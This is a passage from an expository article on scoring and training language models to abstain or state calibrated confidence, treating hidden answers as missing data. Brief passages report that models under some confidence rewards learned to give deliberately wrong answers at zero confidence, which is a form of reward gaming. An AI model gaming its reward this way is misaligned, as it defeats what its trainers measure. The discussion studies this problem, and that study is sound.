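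The check misses errors that a model repeats. With the check and no stated rule, about 13 percent of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro gave and about 37 percent of those that Claude Opus 4.5 gave were still wrong. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by always abstaining, which means they were overconfident.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a test with no stated rule is closer to ordinary use, since users rarely state a penalty. Such a test could also measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, although its designers would have to decide how harmful each error is. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1998", and that the experiment, which ran the four models at their default settings, was not a controlled comparison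 between them.

### Abstentions as missing data

When a model abstains, the answer it would have given is itself a missing value. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) apply Rubin's framework to these answers in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but their method works for any prediction that an evaluator can score.

Let X be a question and S the score that the model's answer earns, or would earn if the model revealed it. Let A be 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. Three quantities then describe its performance:

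selective score = E[S | A = 0]

coverage = P(A = 0)

counterfactual score = E[S]

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and the selective score is its average score on those questions. The counterfactual score is the average it would have earned if it could not abstain.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8 percent and a selective accuracy of 43 percent under ordinary prompting. From that run alone, its counterfactual accuracy could be anywhere from 16.0 percent, if every withheld answer was wrong, to 79.2 percent, if every one was right. The run in which it had to guess puts the figure at about 22 percent. If the instruction to guess did not change its other answers, only about 9 percent of the withheld answers were right, so most of its abstentions avoided an error.

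An evaluator can't always make a model guess. Choe and colleagues imagine a company that offers a free image classifier, which sometimes abstains, and a paid version that always answers. A customer wants to estimate the quality of the paid version from the free one.

In another of their examples, two classifiers each face 100 inputs, half easy and half hard. Both get all the easy ones right. On the hard ones, classifier A would be right 80 percent of the time and classifier B 60 percent, but each reveals only a random fifth of these answers.

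| Classifier | Right among 60 revealed | Selective accuracy | Right among 40 hidden | Counterfactual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 97% | 32 | 90% |
| B | 56 | 93% | 24 | 80% |

Selective accuracy makes the two look almost equal, although A is ten points better overall. The customer can recover the true figure by counting each revealed answer to a hard input five times, which gives A an estimated total of 50 + 5 × 8 = 90.

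### When hidden answers can be estimated

This calculation depends on two conditions. The first is that the scores are missing at random, meaning that S and A are independent given the input. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data. The classifier has no access to the correct label, so, given the input, whether it abstains can't depend on the label.

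The proof assumes that the classifier has one fixed prediction for each input. A language model that samples its answers can violate the condition, as the two-sample check shows. In the example with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the first sample is right 78 percent of the time when the samples agree and 44 percent of the time when they disagree. The hidden answers are less accurate than the revealed ones even for the same question, so an evaluator who estimated their accuracy from the revealed ones would overrate the model.

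The other condition, positivity, requires some chance of an answer on every input:

P(A = 1 | X) ≤ 1 − ε, for some ε above zero

If classifier A always abstained on hard inputs, the customer would see 50 correct answers and nothing else. Its counterfactual accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent and, as with Manski's bounds, more data would not narrow that range. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors of high-stakes systems require vendors to supply a version that answers every kind of input at least occasionally. The vendor would not have to reveal the whole system.

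A version of this problem arose with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that declined some questions under the company's safety policies. Evaluators could count each refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the choice hardly affected Fable 5's overall score on one company's tests, which was 75.14 percent with the older model's answers and 74.92 percent without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 ranked second with those answers, at 93.18 percent accuracy, and 94th without them, at 55.56 percent.

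Substituting the older model's answers for the ones Fable 5's safety system blocked is a form of single imputation, and counting refusals as failures gives Manski's lower bound on the score. Neither figure is the score Fable 5 would have received without the blocking. If the safety system blocks the same questions every time, repeated testing cannot supply that score, because Fable 5 has no chance of answering those questions, which violates the positivity assumption.

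### The doubly robust estimator

In real data, the chance of abstaining varies from input to input and the evaluator has to estimate it. Choe and colleagues fit two models to the test results. One, μ̂(x), predicts the score of an answer to input x from the answers the classifier revealed. The other, π̂(x), predicts the probability that it abstains. For each input they calculate

μ̂(x) + [(1 − A) / (1 − π̂(x))] × (S − μ̂(x))

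and then average the results over all inputs. The first term imputes a score for every input, whether or not the classifier answered. The second term is zero where it abstained. Where it answered, the term corrects the imputed score by its error, with more weight if answers to such inputs are rare. In the example with 100 inputs, each correction on the hard half would have a weight of five.

Statisticians call the method doubly robust because an error in one model causes little bias if the other model is accurate. The bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, so two moderately good models can give a very good estimate.

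Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 2,000 inputs per run. Two classifiers abstained mostly near the boundary between the categories, where they were least certain. Their selective accuracies were 0.86 and 0.81, but their counterfactual accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74. A 95 percent interval for the difference should miss the true value in 5 percent of runs. The table shows how often it missed in 1,000 runs with random forests, which combine many decision trees, for both models.

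| Method | Intervals that missed the true difference | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed scores only | 64% | 0.02 |
| Weighting only | 14% | 0.13 |
| Doubly robust | 5% | 0.07 |

Imputing the scores without a correction gave narrow intervals that were usually wrong, much like single imputation of survey data. But the doubly robust method's intervals missed the true difference every time when it used linear models, which could fit neither the scores nor the pattern of abstentions.

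### When a hidden answer matters

An evaluator should care about hidden answers only if someone might use them. Choe and colleagues give the example of a partly automated car that hands control to the driver when it is unsure. If the driver is not paying attention, the car has to act on its own judgement. A hospital may need a program's opinion on a scan that the radiologist also finds unclear. An auditor may want to know whether a system that predicts reoffending is biased against some group, even in cases it currently passes to a judge.

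The answers hidden by abstentions also matter to a developer comparing two versions of a language model. If the new version answers fewer questions correctly, the developer needs to know whether it has lost knowledge or become more cautious. And users who receive "I don't know" can often get the hidden answer by asking for a best guess.

If a user who gets no answer will look the fact up, the hidden answer has no effect, and a score that combines correct answers, errors and abstentions is enough. Some scores, including an earlier one that Choe and colleagues discuss, give credit for an abstention when the hidden answer would have been wrong. In the example with 100 inputs, the earlier score ranks B above A (0.72 to 0.66) because more of B's hidden answers were wrong. That makes sense for judging the decision to abstain, but not for choosing a system whose hidden answers someone may need.

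### Scores in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a prominent current test from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, penalises errors. Its original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1 and a model that always abstains scores zero. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above zero.

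Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, leaving out the questions that had become too easy. On this version, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, compared with 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This is closer to a rate of confabulation than the overall error rate is. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11 percent. If c is the share of questions it gets right, then c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54, which gives about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1's figures imply that 22 percent of its responses are wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

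These shares show how the ranking would change under other penalties if each model's answers stayed the same. Scores are in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to answering only when more than 35 percent sure. Fable 5.1 is the better choice at lower penalties and Carbon at higher ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it can get at most about 48 percent right. At a penalty of 9, it would still beat Carbon if it got more than about 40 percent right.

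Some newer models abstain less often than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor on the older set of questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more correct answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which left the net score unchanged. The new model scores higher on accuracy alone but lower when wrong answers carry a penalty of 3. Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

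These figures are a less reliable measure of Fable 5.1 because some of its answers came from older Claude models, which took over when a safety system flagged a question. But there is little sign that models had memorised the published questions, since net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

Penalties for fabrication have also begun to affect broader rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main index. The company's version of Harvey's legal benchmark gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, such as a made-up contract date could be, even if it meets every other requirement.

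The models could probably score higher than the table of penalties shows if they were given the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini went from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them after one added instruction. Fable 5.1 might likewise abstain far more often, and avoid a score of −130, if it were told that an error would deduct 9 points.

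## Training models not to fabricate

A scoring rule changes a model's answers only while the rule is in the prompt. To make the change last, developers train the model further. Some methods teach the model to withhold a value it would otherwise make up, some to state how likely the value is to be right, and some to list several possible values with a probability for each, the last of which comes closest to multiple imputation.

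### Teaching a model to abstain

An early method, R-Tuning, relies on fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, prepared the examples in three steps:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares its answers with the correct ones and separates the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. For each question, the program writes out the correct answer and adds "I am sure" if the model got it right or "I am unsure" if it didn't.

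Training then minimises cross-entropy on the answer and the statement of certainty, but not on the question. The main version of R-Tuning keeps the answer in the text, so it teaches the model to flag uncertain answers. One variant replaces the answer with a refusal. Another, R-Tuning-U, sorts the questions without an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the highest response entropy are labelled "I am unsure". The label therefore depends on response entropy, the counterpart of between-imputation variance.

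Zhang and colleagues tested the main version of R-Tuning on three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's correct answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, but in six of those by less than a point. The largest gain was on a multiple-choice test of many subjects, where the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.9 to 68.9. Their accuracy figures cover only the questions the model answered, so they don't show how many of the refused questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

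Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, measured that cost when they used a form of R-Tuning as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and made "I don't know" the target if none was correct. Their own method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The algorithm, called GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and calculates an advantage for each:

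advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If every response except a correct answer earns −1, the two score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With TruthRL's rewards, the group's mean reward is −0.5, so the abstention has a positive advantage (1) and the wrong answer a negative one (−1). In larger groups, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50 percent threshold for a penalty of L = 1.

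Wei and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table gives average results for the larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it had no documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
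| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers increased errors, probably because it taught the model to state facts it hadn't learned. R-Tuning reduced errors, but also reduced correct answers by more than a third. TruthRL produced 5.7 fewer correct answers and 42.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the right-or-wrong reward did. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.13.

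The tradeoff was worse on hard questions. On a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, the smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, abstained 91 percent of the time after TruthRL training. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7 to 5.3 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 7.9 to 3.6 percent.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The next table shows results for Llama with documents available. The threshold in the second column follows from the rewards, and the last two columns give the score per 100 questions at two penalties.

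| Reward for abstaining | Probability needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward of 0, but they compare the versions using an error penalty of L = 1, which matches that reward. With a penalty of L = 3, the reward of 0.5 gives the best result. A developer therefore has to choose the reward for a particular use.

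Training on one kind of question can also damage performance on another. The untrained model answered 83.0 percent of primary-school mathematics problems correctly. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3 percent and got 2.4 percent right. Fine-tuning on correct answers, with no abstentions, also cut accuracy to 16.3 percent, so excess caution was not the only cause. Accuracy stayed at 79.5 percent when fine-tuning used the model's own written reasoning, so training on answers without reasoning probably caused much of the drop. After TruthRL, accuracy was 84.6 percent.

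TruthRL did not improve when the model received an extra reward for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 samples. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels marking those questions, which are fixed and go out of date as the model learns. R-Tuning's labels have the same weakness.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

An abstention reward builds a single threshold into the model. A stated probability is more flexible, because a user who knows the cost of an error can apply the threshold L/(1 + L) herself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses this reward:

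reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls only q in the second line, and the expected penalty is smallest when q = p. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, a use of "proper" unrelated to Rubin's. If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right but reports 100 percent confidence, its expected penalty is 0.40, compared with 0.24 if it reports 60 percent.

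If the model reports its confidence honestly, the whole reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer. Without the first term, c, it could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. When Damani and colleagues used the reward without c on a model they had already trained for accuracy, its accuracy fell to zero.

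Not every proper scoring rule would work in place of the Brier score. The logarithmic score, also common, penalises confident errors without limit. Combined with the same reward for correctness, it rewards a deliberately wrong answer more on average than an honest attempt, unless the attempt has about a 65 percent chance of being right. In an artificial guessing game, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34.4 percent of the time. On real questions, though, the logarithmic version did not fall into this pattern and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

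The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires information from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of these key paragraphs from a third of the questions, both from another third, and neither from the rest. They adjusted the number of irrelevant paragraphs so that every question came with eight in total. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

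| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Abstention reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

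The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model that is right 63 percent of the time and always claims certainty. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA, with about one fewer correct answer per 100. The comparison with the abstention reward is less fair, because the researchers told that model never to abstain when they measured its confidence.

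The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with RLCR had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

Damani and colleagues found a calibration error seven times as large on the six other tests as on HotpotQA. Repeated answers to the same question could also contradict each other, with confidences that added up to more than 100 percent. A version trained on mathematics after some initial fine-tuning scored 43.8 percent on non-mathematical tests, partly because it put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised the score to 49.8 percent.

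*ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to fine-tuning and proves that a model scores best by stating the available confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a model for matching a calibrated target based on entropy instead of a right-or-wrong label. A single answer could then convey much of the uncertainty that a user would otherwise have to estimate by sampling several answers.

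### Teaching a model to give several answers

A user who sees only one answer and its confidence can't tell what else the answer might be. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, therefore extended RLCR to several answers. It trained Qwen3 8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty.

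In one of their examples, a patient has a fever and is coughing up blood, and the model lists tuberculosis at 40 percent, pneumonia at 30 percent and bronchitis at 30 percent. If only pneumonia is correct, the reward is 1 − (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.3²)/3, or about 0.75. Under the original RLCR, a model that gave only tuberculosis, with the same 40 percent confidence, would earn −0.16.

The researchers tested the method on medical cases that can have several acceptable diagnoses. They compared one response containing three answers with three separate samples from a model trained by ordinary RLCR. The single response had higher coverage, a measure of how many correct diagnoses a set contains (0.77 versus 0.65), and used fewer tokens (510 versus 1,378). But its first diagnosis was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary model. The method would therefore be more useful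 to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to check, but less useful to a patient who reads only the first line.

Puri and colleagues also used HotpotQA questions with one or both key paragraphs removed. On these, the three-answer model was less well calibrated than the single-answer one, with a calibration error of 0.31 for its first answer compared with 0.13. Its three confidences tended to add up to 100 percent, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30 percent of the time, and further training did not correct this.

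*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) avoids this problem by adding "None of the above" to the list of possible answers. The model names every plausible answer, gives each a probability, and assigns the remaining probability to "None of the above". For a birthday it doesn't know, it could give 3 July and 15 June 0.3 percent each and put 99.4 percent on "None of the above".

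The method works to some extent without training. On open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.100 with the method and 0.277 when it was asked for one answer and a confidence, and accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 4B with the RLCR reward and a fixed penalty for probabilities that didn't add up to 1. The trained model's calibration error on open-ended questions was 0.093, compared with 0.254 for RLCR with a single confidence.

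Listing alternatives can also reduce a model's accuracy. Prompting Qwen3 4B for a distribution lowered its accuracy on olympiad mathematics and science problems from 73.4 to 67.0 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that such problems leave little room for plausible alternatives. Training raised accuracy to 74.0 percent.

The probabilities in such a list need a clear meaning. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), an earlier prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, also asks for several responses with probabilities, but its calibration test compares them with how often each answer occurs in a text corpus. This test is closer to measuring generative calibration than to measuring whether the probabilities match the chance of being right, and the two can differ greatly for a popular misconception.

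A list of answers with accurate probabilities would serve much the same purpose as multiple imputation. The company with missing birth dates could draw a date for each customer from the model's list, repeat this to create several databases, and apply Rubin's rules. The pooled variance would still omit errors that the lists share, because every list comes from the same weights.

### Does softmax make models overconfident?

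If Van Buuren is right that softmax causes overconfidence, changing the reward may not be enough. For a token with score zᵢ, softmax calculates this probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The formula lets a model produce any set of probabilities above zero, including a flat one, by setting each score to the logarithm of the corresponding probability.

Training could still make the scores too unequal, but pretraining does not seem to be the main cause. Kalai and colleagues explain that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Those models also use softmax, so softmax alone cannot explain why calibration gets worse after pretraining.

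Several results point to post-training instead. Wei and colleagues found that, before any further training, Llama abstained more and erred less when they took a majority vote over more samples. After fine-tuning on correct answers or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, it almost never abstained, however many samples they took. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the right-or-wrong reward pushed nearly all stated confidences to between 90 and 100 percent. Calibration error on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model was already overconfident and its accuracy rose closer to its stated confidence. On the other six tests, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error grew.

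Reasoning can also hide uncertainty. Damani and colleagues calculated the average probability of the tokens in each final answer and found it badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so these probabilities only reflected how likely it was to repeat that answer.

Puri and colleagues counted the different diagnoses among 30 answers to each medical question. A model trained to give one answer produced about four, and one trained to give three at a time produced about eight, partly because each of its responses had to contain three different answers. The comparison also doesn't show how many diagnoses the model would have given before training. But they cite earlier studies in which reinforcement learning made first answers more accurate while narrowing the range of answers a model could reach.

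A low sampling temperature also hides disagreement between sampled answers. Van Buuren used a temperature of 0.7 and a post-trained model, so his experiment cannot separate the effects of softmax, post-training and temperature. A better test would compare an open model's versions from before and after post-training, with the same paragraphs removed from their prompts and both sampled at temperature 1. If only the post-trained version gave near-identical wrong answers, softmax could not be the cause.

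### Drawing from similar cases

As a remedy, Van Buuren suggests that models imitate predictive mean matching, the default method for numerical data in his imputation software. *Predictive mean matching*, a section of his textbook, illustrates it with Mr Whiteside's gas records. To fill in a missing reading, the software takes these steps:

1. It fits a regression to the complete weeks and also draws a second set of coefficients from the range that the data leave plausible.
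2. It predicts gas use for the complete weeks with the fitted coefficients, and for the incomplete week with the drawn ones.
3. It finds the five complete weeks whose predictions are closest to that of the incomplete week.
4. It picks one of these donors at random and copies its actual reading.

A donor can differ from the case it fills in, as long as their predicted values are similar. For a week at 5°C after Whiteside insulated his house, one of the five donors was a week at 10.2°C before the insulation, because the predicted gas use was similar. Every imputed value was observed in some other case, so the method never produces a negative height. The imputations would be improper if they used only the fitted coefficients, as with draws around a fixed regression line.

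Van Buuren gives the example of a language model filling in a person's eye colour. With no other information, the model would draw from the eye colours of the whole population. Given the person's hair colour, it would draw from those of people with similar hair, and its answers would vary less. He offers this as a direction for research and does not test it.

The method suits common attributes better than individual facts. The donors for an unlisted birthday are other people's birthdays, so the model would still almost always be wrong, as it would be with a flat softmax distribution. If the missing fact is the title of an obscure person's only book, copying a donor's title guarantees an error.

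Good donors can also be scarce. In the textbook's simulation with half of the outcomes missing, 95 percent intervals contained the true slope 95.1 percent of the time in samples of 1,000, but 87.6 percent in samples of 50. *Towards an MI-proper Predictive Mean Matching* adds that predictive mean matching makes no sense for truncated data. Events after a model's training cutoff are truncated in this way.

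### What imputation theory could add to training

The statistical rules suggest three further changes to training, which researchers have tested only in part.

One approach is to remove information systematically and require the model's uncertainty to grow by the right amount. The HotpotQA experiments already train on questions with key paragraphs missing. A stricter test would put the same question to a model with two, one and no key paragraphs, and report accuracy and confidence for each version. If accuracy fell from 80 to 50 to 10 percent, confidence should fall to match. If training rewarded uncertainty alone, a model could score well by being vague. The Brier score avoids this by penalising too little confidence as well as too much.

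Removing paragraphs only tests whether a model detects gaps in its prompt. To test whether it detects gaps in its stored knowledge, researchers could train a small model on invented biographies and leave out selected facts, so that they know exactly which facts it lacks.

Developers could also vary why the information is missing. Van Buuren always cut text from the end of a paragraph, and Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs because they contained the evidence, whatever the answer was. Neither method teaches a model that a gap can itself be evidence. A training set could include summaries of drug trials in which some prompts describe a computer fault that deleted results at random and others describe researchers who tended to withhold negative results. With the numbers from the earlier example, the right probability that a missing trial was positive is 80 percent in the first case and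 30 percent in the second. A model that gives 80 percent in both cases incurs an extra Brier penalty of (0.8 − 0.3)², or 0.25, for each withheld trial.

A third change would be to reward models for marking the values they construct. TruthRL gives a lucky guess the same reward as a fact the model has read, and R-Tuning adds "I am sure" after both. A developer could tell them apart by deleting the start date from a lease and asking for a summary, since any start date in the summary could not have come from the lease. She could penalise an unmarked start date even when it is right, and reward a note that explains how the model arrived at it. This would teach the model to produce something like the census flags. She would also have to penalise marks on dates that are in the lease, or the model could earn the reward by marking everything.

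### Errors that these rewards miss

Even with these changes, training would have difficulty correcting errors that a model makes consistently. If every response in a TruthRL group gives the same wrong answer, every reward is −1 and no response has an advantage, so the model learns nothing from that question. If the model abstains on such a question 1 percent of the time, a group of 16 responses has only about a 15 percent chance of containing an abstention that training could reinforce. R-Tuning-U may make the problem worse, because it treats a consistent wrong answer as a sign of knowledge and teaches the model to say "I am sure" about that question.

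RLCR has an advantage here because the same wrong answer gets a higher reward when the model states lower confidence in it. But the model can learn to lower its confidence in wrong answers to new questions only if something distinguishes its false beliefs from its true ones. Suppose 100 questions seem equally familiar to it, and it consistently gets 90 right and 10 wrong. The best it can do is state 90 percent confidence in every answer. It is then perfectly calibrated, but a user still can't tell which ten answers to doubt. A search tool or a second model could help by adding information the first model lacks.

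A different problem arises when the reason an answer is missing is related to the answer itself. All these rewards require an answer key, so training uses only questions whose answers somebody recorded. Suppose a developer trains a model to estimate whether named people have criminal convictions, using people whose records she could find in news reports. If 90 percent of them have convictions, the Brier score rewards a confidence of about 90 percent. Among the private citizens whom users ask about, the figure may be 2 percent. The model would greatly overestimate their chance of having a conviction, even though it was calibrated on the training questions.

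The developer can't detect this by testing on held-out questions from the same news reports, because those questions have the same bias. She would have to randomly sample people whom no report mentions, check their court records, and add the results to the training data.
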